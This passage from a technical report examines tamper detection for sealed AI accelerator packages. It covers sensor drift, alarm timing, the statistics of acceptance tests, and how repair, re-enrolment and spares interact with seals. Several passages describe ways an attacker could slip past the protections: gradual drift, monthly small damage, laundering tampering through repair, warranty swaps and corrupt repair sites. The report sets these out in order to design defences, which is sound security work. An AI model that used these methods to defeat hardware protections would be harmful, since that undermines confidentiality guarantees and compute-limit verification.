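They took the 130 points from one group of 16 values. Garb and colleagues analysed temperature data from the same study and found that, even after compensation, most values shifted by up to 700 points between 20 °C and 60 °C, and some by 1,500. Allowing for 700 points would make the intervals about 1,660 points wide and cut the information in each value from 4.2 bits to about 2.5. Garb and colleagues instead designed their code for 5 to 35 °C, which suits a bank module in a cool room but not an accelerator whose coolant arrives at 45 °C.

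Compensation can also hide damage. Subtracting each group's average removes the drift its values share, but a hole that cuts an electrode also shifts a whole group. In the drilling data, the hole widened the spread of the values by 3,295 points before this subtraction and by 787 points after it, which is still well above the 207 points that temperature added. A safer method would use a separate temperature sensor to predict how far each group should move and treat any other movement as suspicious.

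The running monitor has to limit total change as well as sudden change. Otherwise, an attacker could shift a value by one point per sweep and move it a full interval in about 19 seconds.

The readings drift as the device ages. The device could compensate by storing fresh offsets after each successful start, but an attacker could then do a little damage each month and have the device accept it as normal. To limit this, the device could also keep the factory enrolment and cap the total distance from it. A unit that reaches the cap would need an inspection and a new enrolment.

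### Time to respond

An alarm is useful only if the response finishes before the attacker reaches the secret. At 1 metre per second, a spike crosses a 3-millimetre gap in 3 milliseconds. Reading all the receiving electrodes at once would cut a sweep of the cover to just under 5 milliseconds. Immler and colleagues expect a higher measuring frequency and a faster microcontroller to speed this up by another two to four times. Even then, less than 2 milliseconds would remain for the response, and waiting for four high readings would take longer than the spike's crossing. A monitor can use two thresholds, responding to a cut track immediately and to a small shift only after further readings confirm it.

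Erasing also takes time. Rubin's eight memory stacks can together move about 22 terabytes a second, so overwriting all 288 gigabytes takes at least 13 milliseconds. If the designers encrypt the memory, the device only has to erase the key, which takes microseconds. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* (2025) warns that an on-chip voltage monitor can also react too late for the tamper response to run.

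### What an acceptance test can establish

A vendor may report that its product detected every attack in a test. The strength of this evidence depends first on the number of trials. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence, roughly 3/*n*.

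| Trials without a miss | The miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 per cent |
| 7 | 35 per cent |
| 30 | 9.5 per cent |
| 300 | 1 per cent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent |

Pappu's single drilled hole belongs in the first row. Immler and colleagues describe seven attacks on their covers, all of which the cover's checks would have caught. Even if these had been seven repeats of one attack, the miss rate could be as high as 35 per cent. They were seven different attacks, so there is even less evidence for each. A test plan that divides 300 trials equally among ten attacks has only 30 for each. If all 30 are caught, the upper bound on the miss rate for that attack is 9.5 per cent.

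The same rule applies to false alarms. Showing a rate below one per million checks takes about 3 million checks without an alarm. With 100 units each checked every ten seconds, that takes about three and a half days. The units should go through their full temperature range during the test, because a few days at a steady laboratory temperature is poor evidence of how they will behave over a year of warming up and cooling down.

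The trials must also be independent. Drilling 300 holes in one cover tests only that cover, and 300 covers from one production batch may share a quirk that the next batch lacks. Drilling 300 working AI processors would be too expensive, so most trials will have to use dummy packages with heaters in place of the dies. A smaller number of trials on real products can then confirm that the dummies give similar readings.

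Buyers should ask which attacks the testers tried, especially whether they repaired the damage, worked with the power off and reassembled the package. They should also check that the tests included the enrolment temperature, where the error correction can absorb the most damage, and the hottest operating point, where false alarms are most likely. The vendor should fix the threshold before the test and use it for both error rates. Otherwise it can easily quote a low false-alarm rate at one setting and a low miss rate at another.

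Who did the testing matters at least as much as the numbers. The 1 per cent bound holds only for attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker will look for one that the testers didn't try. An outside laboratory with design documents, spare units to practise on and several months simulates that attacker better than the vendor's own engineers following a script. If the laboratory finds a method that works every time, the miss rate for an attacker who knows it is 100 per cent, regardless of the results of the other 300 trials.

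## Rework and field repair

Legitimate work on an AI processor can look like an attack. Factories melt its solder joints, technicians pull off its cold plate, and vendors take its board apart. Tamper protection has to survive this work, or the owner needs a way to renew it afterwards.

### From the solder oven to the second owner

A package gets hottest when it is soldered to the board. Lead-free solder melts at about 217 °C, and the oven keeps the joints above that temperature for a minute or two. J-STD-020, the industry standard for how well packages tolerate soldering, sets a peak of 245 °C for large, thick packages. As a 70-by-105-millimetre package warms by 220 degrees, the middle of a long edge could slide by up to 77 micrometres, nearly three times as far as in normal operation. A brittle resin patch across the lid's edge would probably crack, so the factory should apply it after soldering.

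Rework heats the package again. Moisture trapped in the plastics can turn to steam and split them, so a technician first bakes the board, often at around 125 °C for a day or more. Hot gas then melts the joints and a suction cup lifts the package. The technician cleans off the old solder, attaches new balls and solders the package down with flux, an acidic cleaning agent that has to be washed off with solvent. Removing the package, attaching the balls and resoldering add three melts. The tiny joints inside the package contain similar solder and may melt too, which can move their voids and change an X-ray scan. An attacker could use a rework record to explain such a change.

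When a processor fails, the owner usually returns the whole board. *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted*, a briefing based on interviews at NVIDIA and the Belgian research centre IMEC, reports that NVIDIA can recover about 60% of returned units, though this figure comes from one interview. If a single memory stack fails, the vendor typically scraps the whole module. *Reverse Supply Chains in Semiconductor / IC Industry*, from the same project, adds that NVIDIA's support teams in the US and Israel check returns first, so several people may handle a returned unit.

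Replacing the lid or the thermal interface beneath it is rare outside a factory. A technician cuts the lid adhesive or softens it with heat, scrapes the old interface off the silicon and presses on a new interface. Indium, a common metal interface, melts at 157 °C, so it melts every time someone solders the package.

Changing a cold plate is more routine. Staff close the coolant valves, loosen the screws in stages to keep the load even, and wipe off the old thermal interface material. Pressing a plate onto 70 by 70 millimetres of lid at a plausible 0.3 megapascals takes about 1,500 newtons, the weight of 150 kilograms. On Rubin, staff also have to handle liquid metal. These alloys usually contain gallium, which attacks aluminium, and a stray drop can short-circuit nearby parts.

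Coolant is typically water with about 25% propylene glycol and a corrosion inhibitor. After a leak, staff have to wash off the coolant's residue and dry the board. Water has a dielectric constant of about 80, compared with about 3 for the plastic in a mesh, so liquid between the electrodes would disturb a capacitive mesh far more than a drill hole would. At the Open Compute Project's 2025 APAC Summit, Meta said that liquid cooling complicates leak detection and response, and described a separate controller that handles both in its Catalina racks.

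Swapping a compute tray disturbs the chip packages least, because the tray slides out with its packages, cold plates and any enclosure intact. NVIDIA's GB300 rack holds 18 compute trays with four GPUs each, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). Chu and colleagues describe Rubin's compute tray as cableless, which should leave technicians less to disturb. Resale also exposes the hardware to vibration, cold and perhaps weeks without power.

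The table gives a verdict on how each event would affect a protection that is already in place and enrolled. These verdicts are judgements based on how each protection works, not test results. "Re-enrol" means the protection survives but needs a new reference measurement. The coating and optical pattern cross the lid's edge, and the envelope surrounds the board and cold plate.

| Event | Coating | Optical pattern | Radio or impedance signature | X-ray signature | Envelope | Bonded shield |
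|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldering to the board | Destroyed | Destroyed | Re-enrol | Re-enrol | Destroyed | Survives |
| Board rework and resoldering | Destroyed | Destroyed | Re-enrol | Re-enrol | Destroyed | Survives |
| Return to vendor, package kept shut | Survives | Survives | Re-enrol | Survives | Destroyed | Survives |
| Lid or thermal-interface replacement | Destroyed | Destroyed | Re-enrol | Re-enrol | Destroyed | Survives |
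| Cold-plate change | Survives | Survives | Re-enrol | Survives | Destroyed | Survives |
| Coolant leak | Survives | Re-enrol | Re-enrol | Survives | Destroyed | Survives |
| Tray swap | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Resale and shipping | Survives | Survives | Re-enrol | Survives | Re-enrol | Survives |

The bonded shield tolerates repair best, partly because it monitors so little. It doesn't monitor the lid, so it survives a lid replacement but can't detect one. The envelope tolerates repair worst because it covers everything that technicians need to reach. The optical pattern needs a new photograph after a leak because dried coolant or a cleaning solvent could change how the particles reflect light.

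### How many units a fleet would open

Lockwood breaks down the 419 unplanned interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, of which 148 came from faulty GPUs and 72 from their HBM3 memory. Spread over 54 days and the 16,384 H100s that *RangeGuard* (2026) gives, the GPU and memory interruptions come to

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.09 per GPU per year

A fleet of 100,000 GPUs would have about 9,100 of these interruptions a year. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* gives 9 per cent as an annual failure rate, but an interrupted job doesn't always mean a dead chip. Counting all 419 interruptions gives about 17,300 a year, or one every half hour. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* uses a similar rate in its illustration, one failure per GPU every 50,000 hours.

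Many faults can be fixed without replacing a device. In a ByteDance cluster, software accounted for 46 per cent of fault tickets and the building's facilities or environment for 13 per cent, according to *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026). *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports 58 incidents in a service running on second-hand V100 GPUs. Staff had to replace a device in only eight of them: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. If the same proportions applied to Meta's 17,300 interruptions, Meta would replace about 2,400 devices a year, only about 300 of them GPUs.

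The older V100 is an unreliable guide to Rubin, and other evidence suggests higher failure rates. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, cites records from the Titan supercomputer, where over 95 per cent of the best-cooled GPUs survived three years. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an unsigned estimate, suggests that 2.5 to 6 per cent of H100-class GPUs need replacing each year, with a central estimate of 4 per cent. *GPU Useful Life* repeats a remark by the analyst Dylan Patel that 15 per cent of deployed Blackwell GPUs had to be returned, but treats these as early failures that testing can screen out.

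| Basis | GPUs replaced in a fleet of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| One GPU in 58 incidents, second-hand V100s | about 300 a year |
| Titan's best-cooled GPUs | under 1,700 a year |
| Unsigned estimate for the H100 class | 2,500 to 6,000 a year |
| Every GPU and memory interruption at Meta counted as a dead GPU | 9,100 a year |
| Patel's remark about Blackwell | 15,000, once |

The calculations below use 4,000 a year, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Warranty figures suggest that the problem is growing. Warranty Week (2026) reports that NVIDIA's claims rose from 0.17 per cent of product sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.90 per cent in the fourth. These percentages are based on the money value of claims and sales across all of NVIDIA's products, so they don't translate into a failure rate. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a much higher IBM figure for hardware failures of 2 to 5 per cent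 a month, many of which needed vendor repair. That figure appears to cover all the hardware in a cluster, so it is a better guide to how often staff open servers than to how often GPUs die.

### Memory that repairs itself

Memory faults are common, but they seldom require anyone to open a package. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, an academic supercomputer. When one of Delta's GPUs finds a faulty row of memory cells, it can substitute a spare row (row remapping). If no spare is left, it can stop using the bad address and end only the affected job. These steps kept the GPU working after about 71 per cent of the serious memory errors.

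Remapping failed on four of 848 GPUs in 855 days, mostly during early testing, and operators probably replaced those four. At that rate, operators of a fleet of 100,000 would replace about 200 GPUs a year, or 0.2 per cent. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the H100 has memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100. If replacements rose in proportion, operators would replace about 650 GPUs a year because of memory faults.

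Cui and colleagues conclude that GPU memory is over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU, but their comparison excludes uncontained memory errors, which made up 61 per cent of the errors they counted. They excluded these because one GPU produced 99 per cent of them. Even so, memory errors accounted for 38.9 per cent of faults in ByteDance clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026).

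A Rubin has 96 memory dies that can fail, compared with 40 in use on an H100. If each die caused interruptions as often as in Meta's run, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would have about 7,100 memory interruptions a year with Rubins, up from about 3,000 with H100s. A buyer who wants to seal a package should therefore ask how many spare rows it has. A generous supply takes up little memory and avoids scrapping a whole module.

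### The cost of a seal that nobody can renew

A package only needs to be opened when the GPU itself is broken, and even then only the vendor can do much with it. A tray also needs to be opened to repair network cards, CPUs and cold plates. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs has 25,000 trays of four, so replacing 4,000 GPUs a year would mean opening up to one tray in six each year, before counting any other repairs.

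If nobody may renew a broken seal, every returned processor becomes scrap. If NVIDIA would otherwise recover 60 per cent of the 4,000 returned each year, the rule wastes 2,400 usable processors a year. That is 2.4 per cent of the fleet's accelerators each year, or 9.6 per cent over four years. If accelerators make up half of a data centre's cost, the four-year loss from scrapping alone is 4.8 per cent of that cost, nearly all of the 5 per cent that Petrie and Aarne tolerate under regulation. The loss would be about 11 per cent at 9,100 failures a year and under half a per cent at 300.

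Renewing the seal is far cheaper. If each unit takes two people three hours at $100 an hour each, 4,000 units cost $2.4 million a year. At $40,000 per accelerator, that is 0.06 per cent of the fleet's price. X-ray scans add to the cost. A coarse scan of a Rubin-sized package takes about 3.5 hours, so scanning every unit before and after the repair would take four machines running all year. Scanning at 5-micrometre detail would take about 39 machines.

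### Enrolling a repaired unit again

Done carelessly, re-enrolment makes any tampering before or during the repair look normal forever. A sound procedure involves the owner and the party that relies on the protection, such as a cloud customer or a foreign government:

1. Before anyone opens the unit, both parties compare its fingerprint with the last enrolment. They also erase its data and revoke its keys.
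2. They photograph the closed unit and X-ray it if the earlier enrolment included an X-ray.
3. A technician at an authorised site opens it in front of both parties and a camera. They log the serial number of every part that comes out or goes in.
4. The technician makes the repair and runs an acceptance test.
5. Both parties scan the unit again and compare the result with the first scan. Everything that the repair didn't touch should match.
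6. They fit a new seal, enrol it, issue new keys and sign a record of the readings, parts, people and reason. Each record contains a cryptographic digest of the one before, so that nobody can quietly delete an entry.

The first step matters most because, if the parties skip it, an owner who has opened a package can break something on purpose, send the unit for repair and get it back with a clean record.

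Data centres already do something like step 4. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fleet in which every repaired server goes through a test of 2 to 2.5 hours that stresses the GPUs, CPU and interconnect. The test heats the packages, so a site could record electrical fingerprints at several temperatures while it runs. A new glitter-filled patch takes longer because it needs the ageing cycles that Moeskops recommends before enrolment.

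Each repair site must then be trusted, because a corrupt site can enrol a tampered package as clean, and the package will pass every later inspection. The risk grows with the number of sites. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one compromise among 20 sites would be about 18 per cent. Having two parties present helps only if they work for different employers. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) suggests inspection teams from several organisations whose members watch one another.

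Inspectors can also concentrate on repaired units. Suppose an attacker has hidden 40 altered packages among the 4,000 repaired in a year, and an inspection detects 90 per cent of alterations. Inspecting 300 repaired units at random gives about a 93 per cent chance of catching at least one altered package, compared with about 10 per cent if the 300 are drawn from all 100,000 units.

According to *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted*, NVIDIA ships a warranty replacement before it receives the broken unit, and the customer typically has ten days to return the old one. A cheater could use this to swap a tampered processor for a clean one, so the first two steps have to happen before the old unit leaves the building.

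Slow repairs are less of a problem. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that the accelerator vendor's servicing schedule was the main limit on how quickly a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators got its servers back. If 4,000 processors a year each spent four weeks away, about 300 would be missing at any time, or 0.3 per cent of the fleet, and spares can cover that gap. Mandava (2026) says in *AutoClusters* that the cloud company Crusoe has a tested spare server ready within five minutes, while manual replacement takes one to two hours.

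### When nobody may open the unit

Buyers who won't accept any repair site can seal in spare processors. The number needed depends heavily on how many processors share the spares. At a 4 per cent annual failure rate, about 15 per cent fail within four years. The table shows how many spares a sealed unit needs for a 95 per cent chance of still having its full number of working processors after four years, if spares fail as often as the other processors.

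| Processors that must work | Spares | Extra processors |
|---|---|---|
| Tray of 4 | 2 | 50 per cent |
| Rack of 72 | 19 | 26 per cent |
| Fleet of 100,000 | about 18,000 | 18 per cent |

If accelerators make up half of the data centre's cost, that adds 25, 13 and 9 per cent to the total. Only the tray exceeds the 20 per cent that Petrie and Aarne allow with high-level backing, but all three exceed the 5 per cent they allow for regulation. Cui and colleagues estimated that Delta would need 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity to cope with GPU failures, even though its staff could repair and reset machines.

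*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of spares. An Ironwood supercomputer has 9,216 of Google's own processors in 144 blocks of 64. Four large jobs use 128 blocks, which leaves 16 spare. Switches with movable mirrors redirect the light between blocks, so software can replace any faulty block with a spare. The routing problem that worried Petrie and Aarne is therefore limited to one block.

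The scheme still depends on repair. If Ironwood's processors failed at 4 per cent a year, each block would have a 93 per cent chance of at least one failure within a year. Across 144 blocks, about one block would fail every day, and the 16 spares would run out in just over two weeks. A sealed version would need spares inside each block or jobs that can run with a processor missing.

An owner could also let the fleet shrink. With no spares and no repairs, a fleet that loses 4 per cent of its machines a year delivers about 8 per cent less computing over four years than one that stays at full size. That may be tolerable, since AI chips lose 85 to 90 per cent of their market value within three to four years, according to an analyst quoted by Gulf News. Letting the fleet shrink also removes the worst machines. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) found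 that "lemon" servers, which fail repeatedly, made up 1.2 and 1.7 per cent of two Meta clusters. Mandava notes that removing them cut Meta's failure rate for large jobs from 14 to 4 per cent.

Under a replacement-only rule, staff remove a sealed unit whole and the vendor destroys it. This rule suits a small sealed boundary. The fleet loses 4,000 processors a year with sealed packages, but up to 16,000 with sealed trays, because each failure also takes up to three healthy processors out of service. The rule also needs witnesses, because a discarded unit with a genuine enclosure is ideal for practising attacks.

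The third choice is an enclosure that can be opened, kept in a guarded building. The online post *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs* argues that in a place like a military base, the box can be maintainable and only has to slow an intruder down. The key assumptions are then that someone will notice a breach and that the parties will respond seriously.

MIRI describes a sheet-metal enclosure with maintenance doors that surrounds eight racks. Cables, water and air enter through conduits with at least two right-angled bends. The enclosure is meant to stop hidden transmitters from sending data out, so it is a poor substitute for a mesh against drilling. MIRI relies on guards, cameras and unannounced inspections to prevent drilling. Based on a three-week study, it estimates that the materials would cost under 1 per cent of the cluster's price, but this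 excludes the guards' wages for as long as the machines run.

### Owners and independent repairers

All of these rules take some control over repairs away from the machine's owner. An owner who can't open a tray can't fix a leaking pipe, and has to wait for an authorised person while the rack is down. Customers who use the machine may gladly accept that in exchange for confidentiality, but the burden falls on the owner.

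The second owner is in a worse position. Goedecke notes that, as of February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100 GPUs, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020. Processors can therefore stay useful long after their warranty ends. *DumpsterCluster* runs a 70-billion-parameter model on V100s that cost $60 each. Its owners had no vendor support and had to learn to diagnose and repair the hardware. If re-enrolling one of those GPUs cost $600 in labour, as in the estimate above, nobody would do it, and a GPU that could not start without a valid enrolment would become waste.

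Companies such as Park Place and Service Express maintain data-centre hardware after the manufacturer's warranty expires. If only the manufacturer can enrol a package, it can also set the price of every repair, refuse to service competitors' customers, or end a product's life by closing the enrolment service. The EU's 2019 ecodesign rules for servers forbid sealing techniques that prevent people from removing parts such as processors, memory and graphics cards for repair or reuse, although they exempt some classes of server. A manufacturer that seals trays for the European market should check whether those rules apply.

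Accrediting independent workshops under the same two-party procedure would ease the monopoly, but every workshop adds another point of trust. Manufacturers could also let owners retire the protection by erasing the keys, after which the processor would run as an ordinary unprotected one. This works well for a seal that only protects customers' data, because the secrets are gone and later customers can see that the protection is off. It fails for a seal that enforces a treaty limit on computing, because a government could retire the protection to escape the limit. In that case, it would be fairer for whoever demands the seal to buy the old processors back at their market price.
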